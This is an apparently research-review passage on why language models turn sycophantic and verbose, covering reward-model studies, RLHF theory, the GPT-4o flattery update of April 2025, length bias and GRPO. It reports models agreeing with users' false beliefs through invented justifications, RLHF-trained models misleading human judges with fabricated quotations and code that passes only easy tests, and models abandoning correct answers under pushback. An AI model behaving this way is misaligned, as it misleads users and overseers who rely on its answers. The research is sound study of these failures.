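In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They compared three kinds of reply. The first only corrected the user (for example, "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me"), the second also explained why the user was wrong, and the third agreed persuasively. They had used a reward model to pick the third from 4,096 attempts. When a user thought the sun looks yellow from space, the agreeing reply claimed that filters on NASA's cameras turn it white.

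The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a reply that agreed with the user's misconception above a bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. This figure overstates how much the reward model favored agreement, because the bare correction was also short and gave no reasons. The agreeing reply usually scored lower than a correction with an explanation, but it still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions, which were the ones Claude 2 rated most likely to be true.

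Crowd workers also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They could not look anything up, and they were judging replies to someone else's mistaken belief. Their errors therefore suggest that they found the false argument convincing, not that they enjoyed being agreed with. Sharma and colleagues call the dataset a proof of concept and warn that a few of the "misconceptions" may be true.

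### Selecting and training for high reward

Sharma and colleagues found mixed results when they tested a simple version of this theory, which predicts that if the reward favors sycophancy, optimizing it harder will make models more sycophantic. They drew up to 32 responses from a version of Claude 1.3 and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. As the number drawn grew, the selected responses agreed less with suggested wrong answers and repeated fewer misattributions of poems.

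During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to give biased feedback and to repeat users' misattributions. With an older model and a different reward model, biased feedback and agreement with suggested answers increased, but repeated misattributions showed no clear trend. The effect therefore depends on the form of sycophancy, the starting model and the method of optimization.

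The team also tested a modified reward model, which scored each conversation after a request for truthful answers and a promise to comply had been added to the start. Picking the answers it scored highest consistently gave less sycophantic results than picking with the ordinary reward model. In another test, the team instructed a model to agree with misconceptions and picked from 4,096 of its answers. On the hardest misconceptions, the ordinary reward model still chose a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for a perfect judge of truth. A reward model can therefore reduce sycophancy and still leave much more of it than necessary.

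Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed. However, in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found capitulation largely absent from base models.

### When optimization increases agreement

Shapira and colleagues explain how the same kind of training can increase sycophancy in one case and reduce it in another. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and suppose every answer either agrees or corrects. Let $p$ be the share of agreeing answers before preference training. The closed-form solution of the RLHF objective multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where a smaller $\beta$ means more optimization pressure. Write $M_1$ for the average of this factor over the agreeing answers and $M_0$ for its average over the correcting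 ones. After training, the share of agreeing answers is

$$p' = \frac{p\,M_1}{p\,M_1 + (1-p)\,M_0}$$

Agreement therefore increases exactly when $M_1$ is greater than $M_0$.

Suppose 30% of answers agree at the start, and agreeing raises an answer's reward by $\beta$. The scaled advantage, the difference in reward divided by $\beta$, is then 1, so $M_1$ is $e$ (about 2.72) times $M_0$. The share of agreeing answers rises to 0.3 × 2.72 / (0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7), or about 54%. With a scaled advantage of 2, it would rise to 76%.

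The small effects in the regression could therefore matter. A 56% chance of being preferred corresponds to a reward difference of only 0.24, but dividing by $\beta = 0.24$ gives a scaled advantage of 1. The reward for truthfulness would offset some of this advantage, since agreeing with a false belief is less truthful.

The effect also depends on how often the model agrees to begin with. If it agrees only 1% of the time, a scaled advantage of 1 raises this to just 2.7%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model that is confident in its own knowledge is largely protected. This protection weakens under strong pressure, though, and a scaled advantage of 5 would raise the same model's rate of agreement to 60%.

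When pressure is weak, $e^{r/\beta}$ is approximately $1 + r/\beta$, so agreement increases if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Under strong pressure, a few answers with very high rewards can matter more than the averages. Suppose 30% of answers initially agree, and all of these have a reward of 1. Of the corrections, 95% have a reward of 0 and the other 5%, which are unusually well explained, have a reward of 5, for an average of 0.25. At $\beta = 5$, where pressure is weak, the share of agreeing answers rises to 33%. At $\beta = 1$, where it is stronger, the well-explained corrections reduce that share to 12%. Strong pressure can also increase agreement despite a lower average reward if a few agreeing answers are exceptionally persuasive.

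A similar rule holds exactly for best-of-$N$ selection, which multiplies an answer's probability by $N U^{N-1}$, where $U$ is the share of the model's answers that score no higher. With 16 draws, an answer at the 90th percentile becomes 3.3 times as likely, and a median answer almost disappears. Selection therefore increases agreement if agreeing answers are overrepresented among the highest-scoring answers.

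### From raters' choices to the reward gap

Only comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting answer can show which kind raters favor. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the agreeing answer's reward minus the correcting answer's equals the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, $\log(P/(1-P))$, where $P$ is the probability of that choice. The average of these log-odds over all such pairs is therefore the gap in average reward between the two kinds of answer, and weak optimization increases agreement if that gap is positive.

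In the Sydney example, two thirds of the instruction-tuned model's corrections were short and one third were padded. The invented raters preferred agreement to the short correction 73% of the time (log-odds of 1) and to the padded one 62% of the time (log-odds of 0.5). Weighted by how common each correction was, the log-odds average 0.83, which equals the reward for agreement, 2, minus the average reward for corrections, 1.17.

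Raters can choose agreement more than half the time even when agreeing answers have a lower average reward than corrections. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons, but its average log-odds of winning is about −0.1, so its average reward is lower, because the absurd answer's heavy losses outweigh the others' narrow wins.

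Raters can be biased toward agreement without favoring one side of an issue. They might prefer an answer that praises a tax when the user supports it and one that criticizes the same tax when the user opposes it. A developer would not remove this bias by balancing the political views in the prompts.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favor agreement. The agreeing answer may seem kinder or more supportive, even to a rater who doesn't share the user's belief. Or the rater may share the user's false belief and so think the agreeing answer is correct. If the second reason is important, the bias should be strongest when people judge answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophantic models than ratings by strangers, but did not test this. One could test it by having the prompt's writer and independent raters judge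 the same pairs of answers.

The theory assumes unlimited comparison data, a reward model that can represent any set of scores, and training that reaches the exact optimum. It also assumes that the Bradley-Terry model, which links choices to rewards, fits the data. When it doesn't, the average log-odds can favor agreement while the fitted reward favors correction. Shapira and colleagues prove that the two still have the same sign if the bias is large enough compared with the error of the fit. For example, if all the true and fitted probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and differ by 2 percentage points on average, an average log-odds above 0.22 is enough.

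### Measuring the gap

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement. They used prompts from the tests by Sharma and colleagues, in which a user suggests an answer or challenges the model's own. For each prompt, they had a model generate 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers, using different instructions for each kind. They scored the answers with three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

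Correcting answers had the higher average reward on most prompts, but agreeing answers did on roughly 30 to 40% of them. That share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. This helps explain the mixed results of Sharma and colleagues, because optimization can make a model less sycophantic on average but more sycophantic on a large minority of questions.

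The team then divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-$N$ selection to answers from a different model. As $N$ grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts. Because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers, the result mainly shows that the gap carries over from one model's answers to another's. In a separate comparison, a model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the instruction-tuned model it started from.

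The size of the gap is less certain than its effect. Shapira and colleagues did not control for tone or length, and the instructions for producing agreeing answers may also have made those answers warmer or more assertive, so some of the measured preference for agreement may be a preference for that style. Large developers use bigger, private reward models, which could behave differently. The paper also derives a correction to the reward but does not test it in training.

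### Wrong answers that convince raters

Raters can also reward a wrong answer because they can't tell that it is wrong. Training on approval can therefore favor falsehood even when the user has no view for the model to agree with, so sycophancy need not be involved. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing.

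In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote programs. The team trained the first model with two different reward models, one based on judgments of such arguments and the other on general chat preferences. They rewarded the second model for code that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people usually checked programs with a few simple tests. After training, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program.

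| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training raised the judges' approval but barely changed accuracy. The trained models supported wrong answers with more believable invented quotations and statistics, and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote. One program that did so passed only 27% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program passed 58% of the full set, but failed the judge's first test. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness does not explain the judges' errors.

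Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the original paper's code. During training, it cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story. The policy could therefore rarely infer the right answer, and the reward could depend only on how good the arguments sounded.

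When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story and switched to a newer language model, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the story again, the newer model's accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as its reward rose, so the change of model or another adjustment must explain part of the difference. They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the tests with people. They say the original team defended the missing information as a realistic feature of human evaluation.

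The human judgments still stand after the critique, but they now show that a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate when neither it nor its reward model has the information to identify the right answer. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary RLHF. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in a commercial product trained on feedback from its users.

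### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known commercial case is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released over April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

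OpenAI has given two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which had led to answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". It planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) dates this explanation to April 29.

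The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gave more detail on May 2. The update had combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also said that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

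The theory shows how a new signal could have this effect. As an invented example, suppose the main reward scores agreement 1 point below correction, while the reward from user ratings scores it 2 points above. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, agreement scores 0.4 points lower than correction overall. At 40%, it scores 0.2 points higher, so further optimization increases agreement. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

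Before release, OpenAI's update generally did well on standard test sets, and users in small trials seemed to like it. Safety tests concentrated on malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let such problems block a release, even when user trials look good.

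The user trials were poorly suited to catching the fault because they relied partly on the same kind of approval that the new reward measured. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, a more flattering model will do well on both the trials and the reward. ChatGPT users also rate answers to their own prompts, which is where Shapira and colleagues expect the strongest bias.

This is good evidence that a change to training can make a widely used assistant more sycophantic while its approval ratings look fine, but weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI called its findings an early assessment, said only that each change "may have played a part", and published no experiment that removed only the user ratings. Its account also implies that the main reward had discouraged sycophancy before the update, so a reward used in preference training need not favor agreement.

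## The view that answers are padded because length is rewarded

To say that an answer is padded, a tester has to decide how long it should have been. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, made that decision in advance for 304 prompts. Their test, YapBench, pairs each prompt with the shortest answer they considered correct, clear and sufficient, and counts the characters a model writes beyond it:

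$$\text{YapScore} = \max(0,\; L - B)$$

Here $L$ is the length of the model's answer in characters, and $B$ is the length of the shortest sufficient answer. When a user asks for the freezing point of water in Celsius, "0" is enough, so $B = 1$. In the team's example, a model also gives the temperature in Fahrenheit, mentions atmospheric pressure and adds that impurities can shift the freezing point. That answer has 147 characters, so it scores 146.

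The prompts are 60 empty or unclear messages such as "help" or "42", 126 short factual questions such as the capital of Australia, and 118 requests for a single line of code. A model's overall score is the average of its median scores on these three groups. Overall scores ranged from 23 characters for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 1,427 for GLM-4.5 across 76 entries, some of which are the same model with and without a reasoning mode.

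Of the 76 models, 50 padded their answers most when asked for one line of code. When asked for the Git command that displays the status of a working directory, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the command, then explained it, showed sample output and listed variations. Another 16 models padded most when the message was unclear. GPT-5 wrote a median of 8.5 extra characters on factual questions and 272.5 on unclear messages.

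Newer models tended to pad slightly more, but the correlation with release date was only 0.21. The baselines also reflect the team's view of what is enough, and some readers may welcome the Fahrenheit figure. Still, models can often write much less. In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) tested prompts that asked for shorter or more focused answers, and report energy savings of 25 to 60% with no loss of quality.

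### Length in human comparisons

YapBench measures padding but doesn't show where it comes from. Preference training may be one source. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models with RLHF on three sets of comparisons. Human raters compared the answers in WebGPT, a set of questions that need long answers. The comparisons for technical questions from Stack Exchange came from readers' votes. In RLCD, a set of conversations, a model wrote one answer normally and another under instructions to be worse, so nobody had to compare them.

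| Measure | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after RLHF | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The last row shows how much the reward rose within groups of answers of similar length. On WebGPT it hardly rose, so nearly all the improvement in reward came from longer answers. The Stack Exchange model had less room to gain from length because its answers were already close to the length limit.

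As with agreement, even a slight preference for length can have a large effect under strong optimization. Suppose two answers differ only in length and start out equally likely, and raters choose the longer one 55.7% of the time, as in WebGPT. At $\beta = 0.1$, RLHF would raise the longer answer's probability to 91%.

The reward models also seem to have exaggerated raters' preference for longer answers. Singhal and colleagues tracked the models' scores during training and found that the two answers in most pairs scored close together. When a model scored one answer much higher, it was usually the longer one, even when raters had chosen the shorter. Length is easy to learn, and the WebGPT reward model had learned little else. When the team balanced the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

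The team then replaced the reward model with a formula that considers only length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward depended only on an answer's length relative to a target $L$. For WebGPT, $L$ was 156 tokens, so an answer of 78 tokens earned 0.5 and one of 156 tokens earned 1. Training on this reward worked about as well as ordinary RLHF, which uses a reward trained on preferences. On WebGPT, automatic judges preferred the length-trained model to the instruction-tuned one in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for ordinary RLHF. The figures were 59% and 58% on Stack Exchange, and 64% and 63% on RLCD.

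The judges' preference for length can't fully explain this result. When the team drew eight answers from the instruction-tuned WebGPT model and kept the longest, the answers averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons. The model trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty helped, because a model that repeated itself would move too far from the starting policy. The trained model may have had to add description instead. Without the penalty, the answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%. Some of the added length was therefore probably useful, at least to these judges.

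DPO can pick up the same preference for longer answers because it learns from the same comparisons. Singhal and colleagues and Borisov and colleagues both cite earlier work in which DPO made answers longer.

### Whether newer reward models still favor length

Developers have since tried to remove this bias from their preference data. In *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), a test of five reward models shows that some now have the opposite bias in mathematics. The team took school mathematics problems and had a language model write a correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct one. The padded versions averaged 477 words, compared with 171 for the originals. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one:

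| Reward model | Correct answer at normal length | Correct answer padded |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Allen AI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The old DeBERTa model couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones of equal length, but it usually scored the right answer higher when that answer was longer. When the right answer was padded, all four newer models more often scored a short wrong answer above it. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection by the developers.

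An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the padded versions, so clumsy rewriting might explain part of the drop. To test the role of length, the team found the direction in each reward model's internal activations that best separated padded answers from normal ones. When they removed it, the Allen AI model's accuracy on padded answers rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, while its accuracy on normal ones hardly changed. This suggests the model was mostly reacting to the padded style rather than to mistakes in the rewriting.

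The reversal doesn't extend to all prompts. On RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models, the newer models' rewards still rose with length, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. But those figures mix different prompts, and a hard question may deserve a longer answer. Preference training depends more on how the reward ranks answers to the same prompt. When Fein and colleagues scored 64 answers to each of 512 general instructions, the correlation within a single prompt averaged between 0.07 and 0.13 for the three Skywork models and −0.06 for the Allen AI model. These correlations are much weaker than the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues measured in 2023, although the prompts and models differ. Public reward models may therefore contribute less to padding than they used to, but the reward models behind commercial assistants are private.

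### Length in automatic judging

Developers also use language models as judges, both to label comparisons for training and to rank finished models. AlpacaEval, a popular ranking, has GPT-4 Turbo compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's, and reports how often the model wins. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that a developer could easily raise this score by asking the model for more detail. The baseline model wins 50% of the time against itself by definition, but it won 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

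To correct for this, Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's choices:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\Big(\theta + \phi \tanh\big(\tfrac{\Delta}{s}\big) + \psi\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

The term $\theta$ measures how good the model is compared with the baseline, and $\psi\,\gamma_x$ adjusts for the difficulty of instruction $x$. In the middle term, $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\phi$ is the judge's preference for length. The function $\tanh$ levels off, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from further length. Setting the middle term to zero after fitting the formula estimates what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long.

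Suppose the model and instruction terms add up to −0.4, $\phi$ is 1, and the model's answer is longer by one standard deviation. The middle term is then 0.76, and the predicted chance of winning is 59%. Without the middle term it is 40%, so the model is favored to win only because its answer is longer.

After the adjustment, the same model scored 41.9% when concise and 51.6% when verbose. The remaining gap may be leftover bias, or the concise answers may have left out something useful. The adjustment also raised the ranking's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous models' answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. With 38 models, that improvement could be due to chance ($p = 0.07$), and the voters may themselves prefer longer answers.

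The models that fell furthest in the adjusted ranking were open models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues note that we would expect this if the models' developers had exploited the judge's preference for length. This evidence is indirect, because the developers may have trained on data that favored length without ever looking at AlpacaEval.

Newer judge models differ in how much they favor longer answers. In *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), five models each judged 50 pairs of answers. One answer in each pair was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and an unbiased judge should have declared a tie. Each model's score is the share of pairs in which it chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter. Llama 3.3 scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12, but with so few pairs,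 scores this close to zero could be due to chance.

When Soumik made an answer incomplete by cutting it short, all five judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time. Most had a stronger bias toward formatting than toward length. When two answers had the same content, four of the five strongly favored the one with headings, lists and other markup, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. Training on such judgments could therefore teach a model to put headings and lists around a one-line answer, even if the judge has no bias toward length.

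### Dividing the loss by length

Reinforcement learning can also favor long answers when the reward depends only on whether they are correct. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced one such effect to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its reasoning models. The model writes several answers to each question, and GRPO compares the reward $R_i$ of each answer with the others in the group:

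$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training raises the probability of every token in the answer if this advantage $A_i$ is positive and lowers it if $A_i$ is negative. GRPO divides the advantage by the number of tokens in the answer, $|o_i|$, so each token gets a weight of $A_i/|o_i|$.

Suppose half the answers in a group are right, which gives right answers an advantage of 1 and wrong ones −1. One wrong answer has 100 tokens and another has 1,000. Without dividing by length, every token in both would get a weight of −1. Dividing by length gives each token of the short answer −0.01 and each token of the long one −0.001, which has the same effect as giving the answers those rewards. If the model can't find the right answer, it therefore does better to write a long wrong one.

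GRPO's division by length favors brevity in right answers, because a short one gets +0.01 per token and a long one gets +0.001. In the Sydney example, a reward for correctness alone left the padded correction 1.36 times as likely as the short one, whereas GRPO would favor the short one.

Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five public implementations of PPO, an older reinforcement learning method whose formula doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining code, where it is harmless because every text has the same length. If so, some models learned to write more as an unintended effect of reused code.

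They then removed the division by length and the division by the standard deviation, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with both the original and corrected methods. Answers grew longer in both runs as the model improved. With ordinary GRPO they kept growing after the improvement had slowed, while the corrected method largely prevented this. It also made wrong answers on the test problems much shorter without hurting accuracy. Some of the growth was therefore probably useful reasoning, and some came from the formula. Because the corrected method removed both divisions, the whole difference can't be attributed to length. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) separately reports that, with a simpler training method, a model that learned from both right and wrong answers wrote more than one that learned only from right ones.

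Researchers disagree about how much this bias matters in practice. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that hard training questions increase the pressure to write more because they produce more wrong answers. But the advantages in a group always add up to zero, so when few answers are right, each right answer gets a larger advantage. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias has little effect in GRPO because right and wrong answers roughly balance, but reports a stronger effect in a variant called GSPO. *λ-GRPO* (2025) holds that corrections like the one by Liu and colleagues remove only part of the bias.

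The GRPO effect is also a better explanation for long reasoning than for padded replies. The answers in these experiments include the model's reasoning, whereas YapBench leaves out reasoning that the provider reports separately. Turning on reasoning hardly changed the YapBench score of Claude Opus 4.5 (97 to 99 characters), halved that of DeepSeek V3.2 (426 to 215) and tripled that of Qwen-Plus (267 to 800). This comparison is between reasoning settings, not training methods, but it gives little reason to think that longer reasoning generally leads to longer replies.

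### Writing more when unsure

A rival explanation is that models write more when they are uncertain of the answer. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2025) call this verbosity compensation in *Demystify Verbosity Compensation Behavior of Large Language Models*. They gave 14 models questions with reference answers of at most three words, told the models to be as concise as possible, and counted any answer of more than three tokens as verbose.

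*Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that GPT-4o gave verbose answers to 29% of the questions on average, and to 50% of those about books and film scripts. Averaged over all models and datasets, concise answers contained 12 percentage points more of the reference answer's words than verbose ones did, even though a longer answer has more chances to include them. Uncertainty rose with answer length in the four models for which the team measured it.

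Zhang and colleagues suggest that padding starts at the first token. When a model is confident, a token that starts the answer has a clearly higher probability than the others. When it is uncertain, the probabilities are more even, and the model may pick a safe opening, such as repeating part of the question. It then has to write more to finish the sentence.

The correlation doesn't establish that uncertainty causes the extra words, because some harder questions may need longer answers. The threshold for verbosity is also very low. When the reference answer was "Jakeem Grant", the reply "Chris Johnson 4.24 seconds" counted as verbose, though it was only a few tokens longer, far short of four paragraphs.

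Uncertainty about facts does not easily explain the long answers on YapBench, since its factual questions are trivial. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 correctly named Alexander Fleming as the discoverer of penicillin, then described the drug's history up to the 1945 Nobel Prize. Uncertainty about what the user wants could still contribute to the length when the whole message is "42".

To separate the two explanations, a tester could estimate how unsure the model is about each question, $u$, and fit a line to the excess length of its answers:

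$$\text{excess length} \approx a + b\,u$$

Here $a$ is how much the model pads when it is certain, and $b$ is how much more it writes as it becomes less sure. If training rewards length in general, $a$ should be higher in the checkpoint after preference training than in the one before. If models pad to compensate for uncertainty, $b$ should be positive, perhaps even before that training. The tester could also put the answer in the prompt, which removes the uncertainty but leaves the training unchanged. Any padding that remained would need another explanation, such as long example answers in instruction tuning or a reward for length.

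The two causes may also interact. Fein and colleagues found that reward models chose the correct answer 22.6 percentage points less often, on average, when it began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A model trained on such a reward might learn to add related facts instead of openly admitting doubt, though none of these studies tested this.

The most direct evidence that answers are long because length is rewarded comes from changing the reward. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack Exchange comparisons by length and trained again, the average answer fell from 257 tokens to 148, shorter than before RLHF, and automatic judges preferred the new answers 57% of the time. Uncertainty can't easily explain that drop unless balancing the data also made the model more confident. Balancing did much less on RLCD, where the reward still correlated with length at 0.62 and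 answers fell only from 94 tokens to 82.

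## At which stage of training sycophancy begins

If sycophancy arises because raters reward agreement, it should be rare before preference training and rise during it. Researchers have tested this by comparing versions of a model from different stages of training and have reached conflicting conclusions.

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) used prompts in which a user describes their background and opinions, then asks a question with two possible answers, one of which fits those opinions. A model that ignored the user's views would side with them about half the time. Yao and colleagues' summary reports that large base models already tended to agree with the user, and that RLHF neither increased nor eliminated this tendency. Wei and colleagues (2023) also found it in Google's base PaLM models with at least 62 billion parameters,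 and instruction tuning increased it. But the blogger nostalgebraist (2023) tested OpenAI's models on the questions about language research and found little or no such tendency in the base models, while only the later, tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

These tests used models from different companies, which had not published their training text. That text may have included examples of assistants at work. More recent studies use open models whose developers release a checkpoint from each training stage and often the data too.

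### Three model families, stage by stage

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters, from Hugging Face), Olmo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion, built on Meta's Llama 3.1 base model). They used the opinion questions by Perez and colleagues and the test of social sycophancy by Cheng and colleagues. They also used SycEval, in which a user disputes correct answers to mathematical and medical questions. Its rebuttals range from a simple objection to one that cites sources. Higher scores mean more sycophancy:

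| Test | Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Preference-trained | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | Olmo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
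| Social | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Social | Olmo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Social | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In all nine comparisons, the instruction-tuned checkpoint scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained checkpoint. Preference training raised the score in only four of them, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

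On SycEval, all three base models gave in more often than their instruction-tuned versions, so the 92% figure doesn't mean that instruction tuning created the sycophancy. The figure also overstates how much of the sycophancy on opinion questions was present in the early stages, because a neutral model would score about 50%. Olmo 3's instruction-tuned checkpoint had 85% of the final model's score, but only 68% of the final model's excess over 50%. Of the 21.9 points that Olmo 3 gained between the base and final models, 8.0 came from instruction tuning, 2.2 from DPO and 11.7 from verifiable-reward training. The last increase is puzzling, because that stage is supposed to reward correct answers. The test leaves out replies with no clear stance, so a change in which questions the model answers clearly might explain part of the increase.

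On the social test, sycophancy increased most during instruction tuning, mainly in emotional validation and indirect advice. The base models already often accepted the user's framing, and this changed much less. Because validation and indirectness are partly matters of wording, some of the increase may reflect a model learning to sound like an assistant.

### Searching the training data

Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They took 450 of the opinion questions and recorded each model's internal activations at the answer letter, once for the answer that agreed with the user and once for the other. The average difference gives a direction in activation space. They scored a training example $x$ by how far its activations lie along that direction:

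$$s(x) = (\bar a(x) - \mu)\cdot \hat v$$

Here $\bar a(x)$ is the average activation over the example, $\mu$ is the average over a sample of the model family's training data, and $\hat v$ is the direction, scaled to length one. A positive score means the example activates the direction more than average.

To check that the direction affects behavior, the team added it to the models' activations while the models replied to 20 users with misguided beliefs. On a scale of 0 to 100, the sycophancy of the replies rose from 23 to about 50 in SmolLM3 and from about 22 to 42 in Tülu 3. It rose only from 27 to 28 in Olmo 3, so the scores for Olmo 3's data are harder to interpret.

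The average instruction-tuning example scored about the same as the average preference example for SmolLM3, higher for Tülu 3 and lower for Olmo 3. But SmolLM3 was trained on 43 times as many instruction-tuning examples as preference examples, Olmo 3 on 17 times as many and Tülu 3 on 7 times as many. The four highest-scoring datasets in each family were also for instruction tuning. Yang and colleagues infer that models get most of their exposure to sycophancy during instruction tuning.

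This inference is weaker than the measurements of behavior. Preference training acts on the difference between two answers, so the number of examples and their average score are poor guides to its influence. In all three families, the preferred answers scored higher on average than the rejected ones, as we would expect if preference training encouraged sycophancy. The highest-scoring datasets also tended to describe named people and use words such as "glad" and "pleased", so the score may partly measure cheerfulness. Yang and colleagues call the scores suggestive, not causal.

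Models that had already undergone preference training wrote much of the instruction data, so raters may have indirectly influenced the models trained on it during instruction tuning. The team found that one public set of human preferences scored lower than both kinds of training data, but this does not show how the models that wrote the examples acquired their own habits.

### Capitulation from pairs that look harmless

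*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect of preference training on Olmo 3. The study used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every tested model had answered correctly. The user then objected in one of 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" or "I think you are wrong. Correct yourself", without proposing another answer. Olmo 3 abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time after instruction tuning, 32% after DPO and 33% after verifiable-reward training.

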